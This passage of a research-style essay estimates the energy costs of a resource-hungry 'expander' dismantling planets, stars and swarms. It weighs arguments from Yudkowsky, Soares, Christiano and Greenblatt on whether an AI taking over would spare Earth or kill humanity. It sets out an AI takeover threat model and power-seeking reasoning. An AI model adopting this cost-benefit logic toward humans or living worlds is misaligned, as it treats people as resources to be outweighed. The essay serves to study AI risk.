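| Source | Energy per kilogram of heavy elements | Solar output for one Earth mass of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 0.08 million joules | 21 minutes |
| The Moon | 2 million | 9 hours |
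| Mercury | 5.5 million | 1 day |
| Mars | 8 million | 1.4 days |
| Venus | 35 million | 6 days |
| Earth | 42 million | 7.6 days |
| Uranus and Neptune | 270 to 330 million | 7 to 9 weeks |
| Saturn | 3 billion | 1.5 years |
| Jupiter | 16 billion | 8 years |
| The Sun | 14 trillion | 6,700 years |

The last column is only a price, since the small bodies don't have an Earth mass to sell.

Asteroids would take somewhat more energy to use than they appear to. A kilogram moved from the asteroid belt to the Earth's distance from the Sun has to change speed twice, by about 11 kilometres per second in total. Without solar sails or some way to recover the energy, this takes around 30 million joules, nearly as much as lifting a kilogram off the Earth. An expander could build in the belt instead, but sunlight there is only about one-seventh as strong (own calculation).

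Material from the moons of giant planets also takes more energy to extract than it first appears. Harry's figure for Jupiter's moons, about three million joules per kilogram, covers only the moon's own gravity. Material from Europa would need another 94 million joules per kilogram to escape from Jupiter, bringing the total to more than twice the energy needed for material from the Earth. For Callisto, which is farther out, the additional energy is 34 million joules per kilogram (own calculation). A moon like Europa that had life would therefore be a fairly energy-intensive source, unless the expander wanted to use the material near the giant planet or could take energy from the motion of other moons.

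The solar system has a little over one Earth mass of material that is easier to extract than the Earth's, and most of it is in Venus (own calculation). The rest is in Mars, Mercury, the asteroids, the Kuiper belt and some moons. This weakens the old argument that there is plenty of easier material elsewhere. An expander that wanted only to build collectors would have enough without using the Earth, but one that wanted several Earth masses of rock would soon have to choose between the Earth and the giant planets.

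The Oort cloud might change that, since it may contain several Earth masses of material in bodies with almost no gravity. Stopping a comet in its orbit 2,000 astronomical units out takes only about 0.2 million joules per kilogram, but the comet then needs about 16,000 years to fall to the Sun (own calculation). It would arrive at more than 40 kilometres per second, and the expander would have to catch it. Machines would also have to travel to a huge number of comets and work with very little sunlight.

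### Lifting matter out of a star

The Sun has by far the largest supply of heavy elements. According to Vidal and colleagues, Hubert Reeves was the first to propose modifying a star, in 1985. He suggested mixing fresh hydrogen into the Sun's core, perhaps using humanity's nuclear weapons, to delay its growth into a red giant. In the same year, David Criswell described how to remove gas from a star and coined the term "star lifting".

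The main methods build on the solar wind, the thin stream of gas that the Sun already gives off:

- **Heating the surface.** Collectors send sunlight, lasers or particle beams back onto small regions of the star until gas escapes. A ring of machines around the equator carries an electric current, and its magnetic field steers the gas into two jets above the poles.
- **Squeezing the star.** In Criswell's version, the machines hover on their own magnetic field. They switch it off, fall toward the star, and switch it on again. The returning field stops their fall and presses gas out at the poles. Several sets of machines taking turns would keep the flow steady.
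- **Spinning the gas outward.** A ring of machines passes over the poles and turns faster than the star, and its field flings gas away from the equator. Turning the ring would need powerful rockets and a constant supply of propellant.

A space elevator could lift gas mechanically, but Harry points out that this would need materials nobody has invented. Caplan's design for moving the solar system uses a Dyson swarm to power the lifting (Centauri Dreams, *moving a civilization the caplan thruster*, 2026).

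The lifted gas would come out in long, thin jets, mostly of hydrogen and helium. An expander might separate the elements with magnetic fields, then cool the heavy ones and let them condense on grains of dust. Nobody has studied in detail how to do this for planetary amounts of material.

The formula for the energy needed to lift a kilogram off a planet, $GM/R$, also gives the minimum for a star. For the Sun, this is 190 billion joules per kilogram. Harry's table has 20 billion, which is about ten times too low. Only about 1.4 percent of the Sun's gas is heavy elements, so one Earth mass of them comes with another 70 Earth masses of hydrogen and helium. Lifting all of this out of the Sun would take at least 8 × 10^37 joules, about 300,000 times as much as dismantling the Earth (own calculation).

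Real methods would use more energy than the minimum. *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) quotes an estimate by Matloff that driving gas off with a laser would take 100 times the minimum. Harry's plan uses about one percent of the Sun's output to lift 5 × 10^19 kilograms a year, which is roughly 13 times the minimum. The table compares these energy requirements with the energy from fusing the hydrogen in the lifted gas into helium (own calculation).

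| Energy used for lifting | Solar output for one Earth mass of heavy elements | Fusion energy divided by lifting energy |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum set by gravity | 6,700 years | 2,500 |
| Implied by Harry's plan | 85,000 years | 200 |
| Matloff's laser | 670,000 years | 25 |

An expander that could fuse ordinary hydrogen quickly would therefore get more energy from star lifting than it used, even with the least efficient method, and the heavy elements would be a by-product. Without such reactors, which nobody knows how to build, the energy to lift each kilogram would have to come from the expander's supply of sunlight, and the Sun would be a very poor source of iron.

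If machines near the Sun's surface could pick out the heavy elements and let the hydrogen and helium fall back, lifting one Earth mass of heavy elements would take about 94 years of solar output instead of 6,700 (own calculation). That is still more than 4,000 times the energy needed to dismantle the Earth, and the machines would have to work close to gas at 5,800 K.

Collecting the natural solar wind wouldn't be enough. Harry gives its flow as 3 × 10^16 kilograms a year, which needs no energy to lift. At that rate, it would take 14 billion years to deliver one Earth mass of heavy elements, longer than the Sun's whole life (own calculation).

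Sunlight alone could not power the project predicted in *On Eating the Sun*, which claims that advanced AI will probably turn half of the Sun into machines and fuel within 10,000 years. All the sunlight from that period could lift only about 0.03 percent of the Sun's mass, and Wright estimates that the Sun would need around 30 million years to emit enough energy to dismantle it. Lifting half of the mass in 10,000 years would require about 1,600 times the Sun's present output (own calculation). An expander could get that much energy by fusing a small part of the lifted hydrogen, but its reactors would have to be far more powerful than the Sun.

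Most research on star lifting aims to preserve planets rather than dismantle them. Scoggins and Kipping want to keep a planet habitable by removing enough gas from its star to stop the star from growing brighter. For the Sun, this would mean lifting about two percent of the mass of Ceres each year, using at least 0.03 percent of the Sun's energy output. The Sun would then stay in its stable, hydrogen-burning phase for a total of 16 to 20 billion years, instead of ten. In Harry's simulation, faster lifting keeps the Earth in the habitable zone, where liquid water can exist, for another 9.2 billion years, compared with 1.7 billion without lifting.

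An expander could do this for its own reasons and also get building material. Harry's lifting rate would produce an Earth mass of heavy elements about every 8.5 million years, or around 600 Earth masses over the five billion years of the plan, which is seven times the mass of heavy elements in all the planets (own calculation).

### Gathering gas between the stars

Interstellar gas and dust do not have to be lifted out of a planet's gravity, but they are spread so thinly that an expander would have to clear a sphere 0.4 light-years in radius to collect one Earth mass of dust. It could instead collect material flowing through the Solar System, because the Sun moves through the surrounding gas at about 26 kilometres per second.

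Suppose the expansion used a net weighing one gram per square metre to collect interstellar dust. At the average interstellar density, each square metre would encounter about 2 × 10^-11 kilograms of dust a year, so the net would take some 50 million years to catch its own mass. If it could also stop gas, the time would fall to about half a million years, but nearly all the extra material would be hydrogen and helium (own calculation). The net's material would be far more useful as a solar collector.

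Magnetic fields could sweep a larger volume without a physical net. Harry proposes giving Jupiter an artificial magnetic field and using lasers to strip electrons from passing hydrogen and helium so the field can pull them in. The system would capture gas within 5.7 million kilometres at 300 kilograms a second. At that rate, collecting an Earth mass of gas would take about 600 trillion years, and each kilogram would take around 90 times the minimum energy needed to lift a kilogram of gas off the Sun (own calculation).

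Harry aims to keep a fusion-powered artificial sun going for a single planet, so a slow supply of interstellar gas is enough. The gas makes sense as fuel because fusion would return far more energy than the lasers used. As building material, it would be useful only to an expander that had run out of planets and stars or was prepared to wait an extraordinarily long time.

### The order of use

A newly arrived probe would probably start with asteroids and small moons, where it could launch material with little energy. It might then move on to a planet like Mercury, which has strong sunlight and no air. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* recommends Mars instead, but mainly because people from Earth could reach it more easily and work in its milder temperatures, which wouldn't matter to a machine from another star. The paper rules out Earth and Venus as places to build a swarm,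 partly because of their stronger gravity and thicker air.

Once the swarm was complete, the sources would no longer have to be used in a strict order because of limited energy. Dismantling the Earth would use only about two millionths of the Sun's output if the planet's surface were at 2,000 K and half the power became heat (own calculation). Since each planet has its own limit on how fast it can lose heat, an expander in a hurry would dismantle all of them at once. It would leave the living planet for later only if its machines were more useful elsewhere or the planet was worth more intact.

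The Sun could even supply material about as fast as the Earth could. Dismantling the Earth at that temperature would take roughly 28,000 years. In that time, the Sun's whole output could lift about four Earth masses of heavy elements from the Sun at the minimum energy, or a third of an Earth mass at the efficiency of Harry's plan (own calculation). But this would leave no sunlight for anything else, whereas dismantling the Earth would use almost none.

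A living planet like the Earth is therefore a small source of matter, but one that takes little energy to dismantle. Ranked by energy alone, it comes after the small bodies and the smaller rocky planets, ahead of the giant planets, and very far ahead of the star. An average star probably has far more rocky material close in than the Sun does, so the expander could use a good deal of other rock there before the living planet was the remaining source that took the least energy to use.

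## What would it cost to leave a living planet alone?

An expander that spares a living planet gives up the planet's matter and some of the star's light. It may also lose time, and it has to do some maintenance for as long as the planet stays habitable. If it spares only one planet, the delay is by far the largest loss as a share of everything the expander could ever reach. If it spares every living planet, the matter it gives up may be the larger loss.

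Earth has about 0.02 percent of the Solar System's heavy elements, counting those in the Sun. An expander that wanted these elements for permanent storage would lose about 0.02 percent of its capacity by leaving Earth alone. If it instead made them all into cold radiators, it would lose only about 0.005 percent of its computing, because computing grows with the fourth root of the radiators' mass (own calculation).

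### The usual figure for light

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, calculates that leaving the Earth its sunlight would mean giving up 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's wealth, when he had $170 billion, would be $77. *If Anyone Builds It* correctly gives the share as one part in 2.2 billion, but the percentage beside it (0.0000045 percent) is 100 times too large.

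This figure includes only the light that lands on the planet, so it is the least an expander could give up while supplying full natural sunlight. A hole in a swarm near the Sun would have to let out far more light, because the Sun has width and the Earth moves.

Suppose the swarm is at Mercury's distance from the Sun, 57.9 million kilometres. If the Sun were a point, the light bound for the Earth would pass through a hole about 5,000 kilometres wide. The real Sun is 1.39 million kilometres across, and the Earth gets light from its whole disk. The rays form a tapering beam, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as the Earth at the other. For a star of radius $R_s$, a planet of radius $R_p$ at distance $d$, and a swarm at distance $a$, the beam's radius where it crosses the swarm is

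$$r = R_s\left(1 - \frac{a}{d}\right) + R_p\,\frac{a}{d}$$

and the gap covers a fraction $(r/2a)^2$ of the sphere. For the Earth (own calculation):

1. The swarm is at 0.387 of the Earth's distance, so $r$ is 0.613 × 696,000 + 0.387 × 6,371, or about 429,000 kilometres.
2. The fraction is (429,000 / 115.8 million)², or about 1.4 × 10^-5.

That is 30,000 times the usual figure. In Yudkowsky's comparison, Arnault would have to give up about $2.3 million. A swarm closer to the Sun would need a larger gap. At 23 million kilometres, where the collectors would run at about 1,000 K, it would cover 1.6 × 10^-4 of the sphere.

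Nearly all of this extra light misses the planet, because at the Earth's distance from the Sun it has spread over a spot 4.4 million kilometres wide, about 350 times the Earth's width. The expander can't solve this just by making the hole smaller. If the hole were 5,000 kilometres wide, only a tiny patch of the Sun would be visible from the Earth, which would get about a 30,000th of its normal light.

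### A gap that follows the planet

*If Anyone Builds It* notes that a gap in the collectors that follows the Earth is possible but hard to arrange, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster. A collector at Mercury's distance goes round the Sun in 88 days, while the Earth takes a year.

An obvious solution is to leave the gap's whole yearly path empty. That path is a band 858,000 kilometres wide, covering $r/a$, or about 0.7 percent, of the sphere (own calculation). One answer in *What are efficient Dyson spheres probably made of?*, a LessWrong forum discussion, gives a similar width of 0.8 million kilometres for a belt that would hide the Sun from the Earth. Treating the Sun as a point would reduce the band to 4 × 10^-5 of the sphere, but a band that narrow would let less than one percent of the normal sunlight reach the Earth.

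A more basic problem is that ordinary orbiting collectors cannot stay out of the empty band. Every free orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so it crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice each time around. The expander would have to use sheets light enough for sunlight to hold them up, which can hover in one place. Sheets that circled the Sun once a year, in step with the Earth, would have to be almost as light, because at Mercury's distance sunlight would need to support 94 percent of their weight (own calculation).

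Heavier collectors could turn edge-on whenever they passed between the Sun and the Earth. A collector on a random orbit at Mercury's distance would have to do this for about four hours, roughly once every 30 years (own calculation). The swarm would lose 1.4 × 10^-5 of the Sun's light, the same fraction as with a moving gap, but no part of the sphere would have to stay empty.

### Getting the lost light back

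The expander could recover most of the light that misses the Earth by placing more collectors just beyond it. They would have to fill the spot 4.4 million kilometres wide, but their area would be only about 0.04 percent of the main swarm's (own calculation). At that distance they would orbit the Sun in about a year, so they could keep pace with the Earth, though they would need steering because its gravity would disturb them. The loss would then be close to 4.5 × 10^-10 again.

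Another option is to close the gap and light the planet artificially. Someone in the LessWrong discussion suggested that an AI "nice" enough to spare the Earth would probably beam it some "reconstituted sunlight". Plain mirrors in the swarm would do this badly, because sunlight reflected from Mercury's distance would spread over a spot more than two million kilometres wide by the time it reached the Earth. Sending power to lamps near the planet would work better.

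The Earth normally receives 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If a third of the light that the swarm collects becomes usable power, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, and half of that power becomes lamplight, the expander has to collect six times as much energy as it delivers. Replacing the Earth's sunlight with lamplight would then take about 2.7 × 10^-9 of the Sun's output (own calculation).

| How the Earth gets its light | Share of solar output given up |
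|---|---|
| Gap, with collectors behind the Earth | about 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| Lamps powered by the swarm | 2.7 × 10^-9 |
| Moving gap, or collectors that turn edge-on | 1.4 × 10^-5 |
| Permanently empty band | 7 × 10^-3 |

The lamps might not have to replace all the sunlight. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* estimates that plants, plankton and solar panels together use only about 0.5 percent of the sunlight absorbed at the surface. Most of the rest warms the planet, and the swarm's waste heat could do that instead. Lamps that emitted only the colours plants use might therefore need less than 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output. This would keep plants growing, but it would change the weather and what animals can see, so it would not leave the planet quite as it was.

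If the expander took the whole star apart, it could still keep the planet alive with lamps. Fusing enough hydrogen to light the Earth for five billion years, with half the energy lost on the way, would use about 4 × 10^-11 of the Sun's mass (own calculation).

### Heat from the swarm

If a complete swarm at Mercury's distance gave off its waste heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much infrared as it now does sunlight. If a gap in the swarm also let natural sunlight through to the Earth, the total would double, and the Earth would become far too hot for most life.

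Building farther out does not solve this. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, considers a sphere of solar panels beyond the Earth's orbit, which would not block the Earth's sunlight but would surround the planet with warm panels. A complete sphere would warm the Earth by 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters proposes a partial sphere instead, at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would generate electricity equal to four percent of the Sun's output and warm the Earth by less than three degrees. An expander that accepted this limit would give up most of the power it could otherwise generate.

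Shielding the planet would take far fewer resources. A reflective screen could sit between the Earth and the swarm, about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, where the combined gravity of the Sun and the Earth lets an object keep pace with the planet. It would need a radius of about 640,000 kilometres to hide a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, and a small hole in the middle to let the sunlight through. At 100 grams per square metre, it would contain as much material as an asteroid 45 kilometres across (own calculation). The expander could also aim its radiators away from the Earth, which would use less material but restrict how it built the swarm.

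### Maintenance

A swarm needs constant maintenance whether or not it has a gap. *Ground to Dust* (2025), a study of how abandoned swarms break up, finds that the expected time before a collector on a random orbit has a collision can be as short as its orbital period divided by the fraction of the star the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at Mercury's distance, that is 88 days. Jupiter's gravity alone would destroy an untended swarm at the Earth's distance within a few hundred thousand years. *Dust to Dust* (2026) adds that a swarm can break up faster than the collision time suggests, because collisions produce many small fragments, each of which can shatter a whole collector.

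The expander therefore has to track and steer its collectors anyway. Making each one turn aside for a few hours every 30 years would add very little work.

Extra equipment such as the heat screen could use more material over time. If the expander replaced the screen every century and threw the old one away, it would use an Earth mass of material in five billion years, as much as dismantling the planet would have yielded. If it recycled 99 percent of each screen, it would use about one percent of an Earth mass (own calculation).

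The expander might also want to guard against whatever lives on the planet. Christiano, commenting under *But why would the AI kill us?*, asserts that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to well below one in a billion. He gives no calculation, but watching a planet of microbes or forests should be much easier than watching people, since the expander would mainly need to check occasionally that nothing there had begun to develop technology.

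Sparing the planet could even keep it habitable for longer than it would be naturally. An expander that controlled the gap through which sunlight reaches the planet could let through a slightly smaller share of the light as the Sun grew brighter.

### What a year's delay costs

Leaving the home planet intact might slow the expander down, and every year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Even light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant ones, because the remaining distance will eventually grow faster than light can cross it.

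Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving now can reach only places that are at present within 16.5 billion light-years. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius, measured in today's distances, shrinks by about one light-year every year. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius $R$, the share lost each year is

$$\frac{3}{R} = \frac{3}{16.5\ \text{billion}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-10}$$

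or about one part in five billion. That is about three galaxies a year. Slower craft reach a smaller region, but they lose almost the same proportion of it with each year of delay, as long as they travel faster than about two percent of the speed of light.

In a later comment, Ord says the yearly loss rises to $4/R$, or about 2.4 × 10^-10, if it also matters how early the expander arrives, for instance because starlight goes unused until then.

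| Delay | Share of the reachable galaxies lost (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| One day | 5 × 10^-13 |
| One month | 1.5 × 10^-11 |
| One year | 1.8 × 10^-10 |
| 31 years, as long as the plan for Mercury | 6 × 10^-9 |
| 1,000 years | 1.8 × 10^-7 |
| One million years | 1.8 × 10^-4 |

In absolute terms, however, a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, which is billions of stars, in exchange for one planet.

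The rate depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the energy that accelerates the universe's expansion has a constant density. Ord explains that the results would be roughly similar if this energy thinned out slightly over time. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, galaxies would not keep moving out of reach in this way, and the loss from delay would be much smaller. Rivals could make the loss larger. If other civilizations typically started a billion light-years apart and each kept whatever it reached first, the loss from a year's delay could be about one part in 300 million.

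An expander would lose less by pausing to spare the home planet than the table suggests if it had useful research to do in the meantime. Ord points out that a year of preparation is worthwhile if it makes the craft faster, or the project more likely to succeed, by even one part in five billion. Bostrom (2003) similarly argued that, for humanity's own future in space, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

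### How long would sparing the Earth take?

Christiano guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion, largely by avoiding delay. Christiano argues that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat as a by-product, so keeping the Earth livable means slowing down. At Ord's rate, the range corresponds to a delay of between two days and five and a half years (own calculation). Christiano guesses that the delay would be "more like a month than a year", and a month's delay would lose about one part in 66 billion of the resources. Christiano adds that people who expect AI to improve extremely quickly, as many at MIRI do, should expect a delay of only hours or days.

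The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar answer in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025). Greenblatt expects that keeping people physically alive would probably slow industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, but still probably less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Scanning people's brains and running them on computers might take only a trillionth.

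The step from delay to lost resources is sound in both cases, since even a full year's delay would lose well under a billionth of the resources. The length of the delay is a judgement, as neither Christiano nor Greenblatt models how an AI's industry would grow with and without the Earth. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

Industry on a living planet can grow only until its waste heat becomes a problem. Balbi and Lingam (2024) find in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that if a planet's energy use keeps growing exponentially, the heat harms life and eventually removes the liquid water, whether the energy comes from the star or from fuels on the planet. Waste heat equal to one percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would be about 70 times humanity's present energy use. It would warm the planet by around 0.6 degrees, before counting amplifying effects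 such as extra water vapour. Energy use would reach that level after about six doublings from today's (own calculation).

After that, an AI that wanted to keep the Earth livable would have to do its growing in space. The delay then depends on how much more equipment it could have sent there by using the Earth up first. If that is $K$ times as much, and industry in space doubles in a time $T$, the AI needs an extra

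$$T \times \log_2 K$$

to catch up. Suppose $K$ is 1,000, which takes about ten doublings (own calculation):

- If industry doubles every three days, the delay is a month, and the cost is one part in 66 billion.
- If it doubles every week, the delay is ten weeks, and the cost is one part in 29 billion.
- If it doubles every six months or so, as the swarm does in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, the delay is about five years, and the cost is one part in a billion.

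The delay is therefore under a month only if growth is extremely fast or using up the Earth gives only a small head start. The head start could well be small, because an AI can send equipment to space without destroying the biosphere. Even in the slow case, the loss is only about a billionth, so Christiano's range looks reasonable for a single AI with no rivals nearby.

Delay would matter more to an AI racing others for resources. Christiano notes that a couple of days hardly matter to a society as a whole, but could give one competing AI a much larger share of the resources. Such an AI might count the delay as losing a noticeable part of all the resources, rather than a few stars.

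### Why a distant living world costs less time

Delay matters mainly on the planet where the expander starts, because every week lost before its first probes leave for other stars holds up the whole expansion.

Once a swarm is running, the home planet no longer matters much for the speed of expansion. *Space races*, a report on the fastest way to settle the universe, cites an earlier result that a small fraction of one solar system would be enough to send self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy. Beren (2026), in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, estimates that reaching them all would take between a billion and a trillion tiny probes.

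A probe that starts on an asteroid or a small moon would lose almost no time by leaving the living planet alone, since a planet of Earth's size could not supply material quickly. Even if sparing the planet slowed work in one system, the expansion could send its next probes from a neighbouring star. The delay would make galaxies unreachable only if the expansion could send probes onward from that system alone.

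The expander would therefore lose resources to delay about once, but it would give up matter and light, and spend resources on maintenance, in every system with a living planet. Ord estimates that there are at least 10^21 stars within reach. The Earth's heavy elements are about 2 × 10^-25 of the total across that many systems, so even a one-second delay at the start would lose the expander more than the planet's whole mass is worth (own calculation). Greenblatt is right that the slowdown would be the main loss if the expander spared only the Earth.

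If a fraction $f$ of systems has a planet like the Earth, a rule of sparing every living planet gives up $f/5{,}000$ of all the heavy elements. That is more than a one-month delay would lose if more than about one system in 13 million has such a planet (own calculation).

How much light the expander would lose by sparing living planets depends heavily on how it builds its swarms. If it placed collectors behind each living planet, it would lose at most 4.5 × 10^-10 of all starlight, even if every system had such a planet. If it used a worse design and left a permanently empty band around each star with a living planet, it would lose 0.7 percent of that star's light, a larger share than the 0.02 percent of the system's heavy elements it would give up by sparing the planet.

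## Does a very small gain still settle the decision?

A very small gain settles the decision for an agent that always prefers more resources and places no value on the living planet. Such an agent dismantles the planet whenever the material is worth more than the work of extracting it. If the agent places even a slight value on the intact planet, the decision depends on how it weighs that value against a gain that is tiny compared with everything else it owns.

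### The billionaire and the anthill

In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky disputes the inference from "the solar system is large" to "superintelligences will leave the Earth alone". Nobody concludes from Bernard Arnault's fortune that he will give a stranger $77, which is about the same fraction of his wealth as the Earth receives of the Sun's light. Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but Yudkowsky's point is that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune. Spending at random wouldn't help the stranger either, because Arnault could pay for about 2.2 billion things at $77 each, and there are far more things than that to pay for.

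Critics reply that the real Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and might well pay $77 to stop an alien species from dying out. That is probably true, but the comparison is about a mind that doesn't care about the recipient, and Yudkowsky grants that Arnault may have done some good. A better objection is that humans would only be asking to keep what they already have. Many people who wouldn't give a stranger money also wouldn't rob one, but an agent makes that distinction only if its values include it.

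Soares's point that an indifferent AI can take both the star and the planet leads to the same conclusion. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares stresses that this point only explains why an AI would kill people if it were utterly indifferent to them, and that the case for expecting such indifference is made elsewhere.

The online material to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI wouldn't necessarily keep people alive just because doing so took little power. Eight billion people at 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts, which is trivial for anything that can harvest stars. But most people don't give the nearest anthill enough sugar to keep it in surplus, or keep a pile of forty-one stones in the house, although either would take almost no money or effort. An AI would use the 800 gigawatts to support people only if it cared about the result more than about anything else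 it could do with the power.

The anthill is a better analogy for a distant living world than the billionaire is, because ants can't ask for anything. But the anthill analogy is about withholding help. People don't feed ants, but they don't dig up every anthill for its soil either. Most ants do well anyway because they need nothing from people, whereas a planet outside a finished swarm needs light. The analogy is therefore a good argument that an indifferent expander would let the planet freeze or overheat, but a weak argument that it would dismantle the planet.

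Chimpanzees are a closer parallel. *Can the AI be satisfied*, also on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that both chimpanzee species are endangered even though many people care about them and hardly anyone wishes them harm. But people also want land and wood, and they can take the chimpanzees' territory without giving up any of their own.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to give this kind of reasoning a mathematical basis in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), quotes their thesis that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources" under very general assumptions. For a planet, the conclusion depends heavily on whether the material counts as "available", since extracting it uses resources.

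People sometimes read more into related theorems than they prove. Turner and colleagues (2021) studied small model worlds in which an agent moves between rooms, and proved that some moves leave it with more power to achieve whatever goals it may have. Shutting down leaves it with very little, so few goals favour it. They also conjectured that agents who care about the distant future would accumulate resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they give no extended argument for this step. The gap doesn't change what a resource-maximizing expander would do, since it wants resources by definition, but it matters for judging how likely anyone is to build one.

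### The decision as an inequality

Dismantling a planet is better for the expander than sparing it if

$$M - E - D - F > W$$

where

- $M$ is the value of the extracted material,
- $E$ is the value of the energy used to lift it,
- $D$ is the loss from delaying other work,
- $F$ is the fixed cost of planning the operation, sending the first machines and running the risk that something goes wrong,
- $W$ is the value of the intact living planet, minus the cost of sparing it.

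The expander can also ignore the planet, neither dismantling it nor keeping it habitable. That option has a value of zero. If both sides of the inequality are negative, the expander leaves the planet where it is, and any life that depends on starlight dies once the swarm is complete.

Soares's test of whether a resource yields more than it takes to extract compares only $M$ with $E$.

For an Earth-like planet beside a star like the Sun, $E$ is tiny once a swarm is running. If half the power is lost as heat, dismantling the planet uses about 15 days of solar output, or 8 × 10^-12 of what the Sun will emit over the next five billion years. The planet's material is about 2 × 10^-4 of the system's heavy elements. An expander that cared equally about losing a given percentage of its matter or its energy would therefore value the material more than 20 million times as highly as the energy needed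 to dismantle the planet (own calculation). But an expander that only wanted light could build enough collectors from a large asteroid. $M$ would then be practically zero, and even this small $E$ would be reason enough to leave the planet intact.

Motives other than material gain mostly enter through $W$:

- Fear of a future rival lowers $W$, because the danger comes from keeping the life alive. It doesn't raise $M$, since a dead planet is equally harmless whole or in pieces.
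- Scientific interest raises $W$, but perhaps only until the expander has learned what it wanted to know.
- Trade raises $W$ if somebody will pay for the planet's survival. Yudkowsky compares people who hope to buy sunlight from a superintelligence to someone trying to get $77 from Arnault for an Oreo cookie. The sale fails if Arnault can get the cookie for less elsewhere. Microbes have nothing to sell at all, so a third party would have to pay.
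- Caution raises $W$ if stronger beings might punish an expander that destroys living worlds. Suppose one system in a thousand has a planet like the Earth, and punishment would take away one percent of everything the expander owns. Sparing all the living planets would then be worthwhile if the chance of punishment were above about one in 50,000 (own calculation).

The last three motives don't require any concern for living things, so indifference doesn't guarantee that $W$ is zero.

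### Christiano's reply and the answers to it

Christiano, also commenting under Soares's post, objects that if killing humanity adds at most a billionth to an AI's resources, even a very faint preference about humanity outweighs the gain. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, or honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, like people's, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that rules out a little concern for the civilization that built it.

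An AI might instead prefer not to spare the Earth, because it dislikes people or wants this planet in particular as a giant data centre. Christiano claims only that such preferences, whether for or against sparing the Earth, matter more than the material.

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt roughly estimates an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and around a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together, these estimates imply about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that a slight endorsement of human welfare could be enough for humanity to live well on very limited resources.

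Any concern an AI has for its makers does not carry over to a distant living planet, so its motive for sparing one has to cover life in general. Sparing every living planet also means giving up more than sparing the Earth alone. If a fraction $f$ of systems has a planet like the Earth, the AI gives up $f/5{,}000$ of the heavy elements. The table shows how rare living planets would have to be for an AI to accept this loss, depending on how much it is willing to give up (own calculation).

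| Share of its heavy elements the expander would give up | Covers every living planet if they occur in fewer than |
|---|---|
| One trillionth | 1 system in 200 million |
| One billionth | 1 system in 200,000 |
| One millionth | 1 system in 200 |

If living planets were more common than that, the expander might keep a sample. If there were one in every thousand systems, leaving a billionth of the heavy elements unused would spare about one living planet in 200.

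*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to arguments like Christiano's by saying that a small preference for preserving humans would act alongside the AI's other preferences. Even people who want to preserve nature might remove agonizing parasites and child-killing mosquitoes from it if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. In one of the page's examples, an AI counts all life forms nearly equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes.

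This answer is more damaging for a distant biosphere than for humanity. Christiano's idea of kindness rests largely on respecting what existing creatures want, and microbes don't want anything. An expander that simply liked life might prefer more of it. Life on Earth occupies a thin layer on top of a great deal of rock. The Earth's mass would provide about 1.2 million times its present surface area if it were spread out at ten tonnes per square metre, which is enough to shield living things from cosmic rays (own calculation). A preference for life would save the planet only if it were for that particular biosphere, in that place.

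A critic of Greenblatt's post raised a different objection, that an AI that cares slightly about something need not give it even a slight share of its resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents doesn't spend one percent of the fruit budget on apples, and may never buy one. A billionth of the reachable galaxies could still be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars, and an AI that slightly preferred an inhabited Earth to an empty one might prefer the galaxy to either. Its preference for an inhabited Earth would also compete with its other weak preferences, such as making the planet beautiful by some strange standard.

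Greenblatt replied that the post uses "small motive" differently, to mean a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources when the choice actually comes up. People have such motives, and Greenblatt suggested that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The critic accepted this as a description of humans but thought it a poor fit in general for AIs trained by reinforcement learning. On competing preferences, Greenblatt noted that an AI could keep people alive using few resources while also doing something that destroys the Earth. A living planet can't be preserved in the same way, because dismantling it destroys it.

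Each side is right about the motive it assumes. They disagree about how the value an AI places on one planet changes as the AI grows wealthier.

### An agent that counts every kilogram equally

Let $u(R)$ be the value an agent gets from resources $R$, and $m$ the material in one planet. Leaving the costs aside, the agent spares the planet if

$$W > u(R) - u(R - m) \approx u'(R) \times m$$

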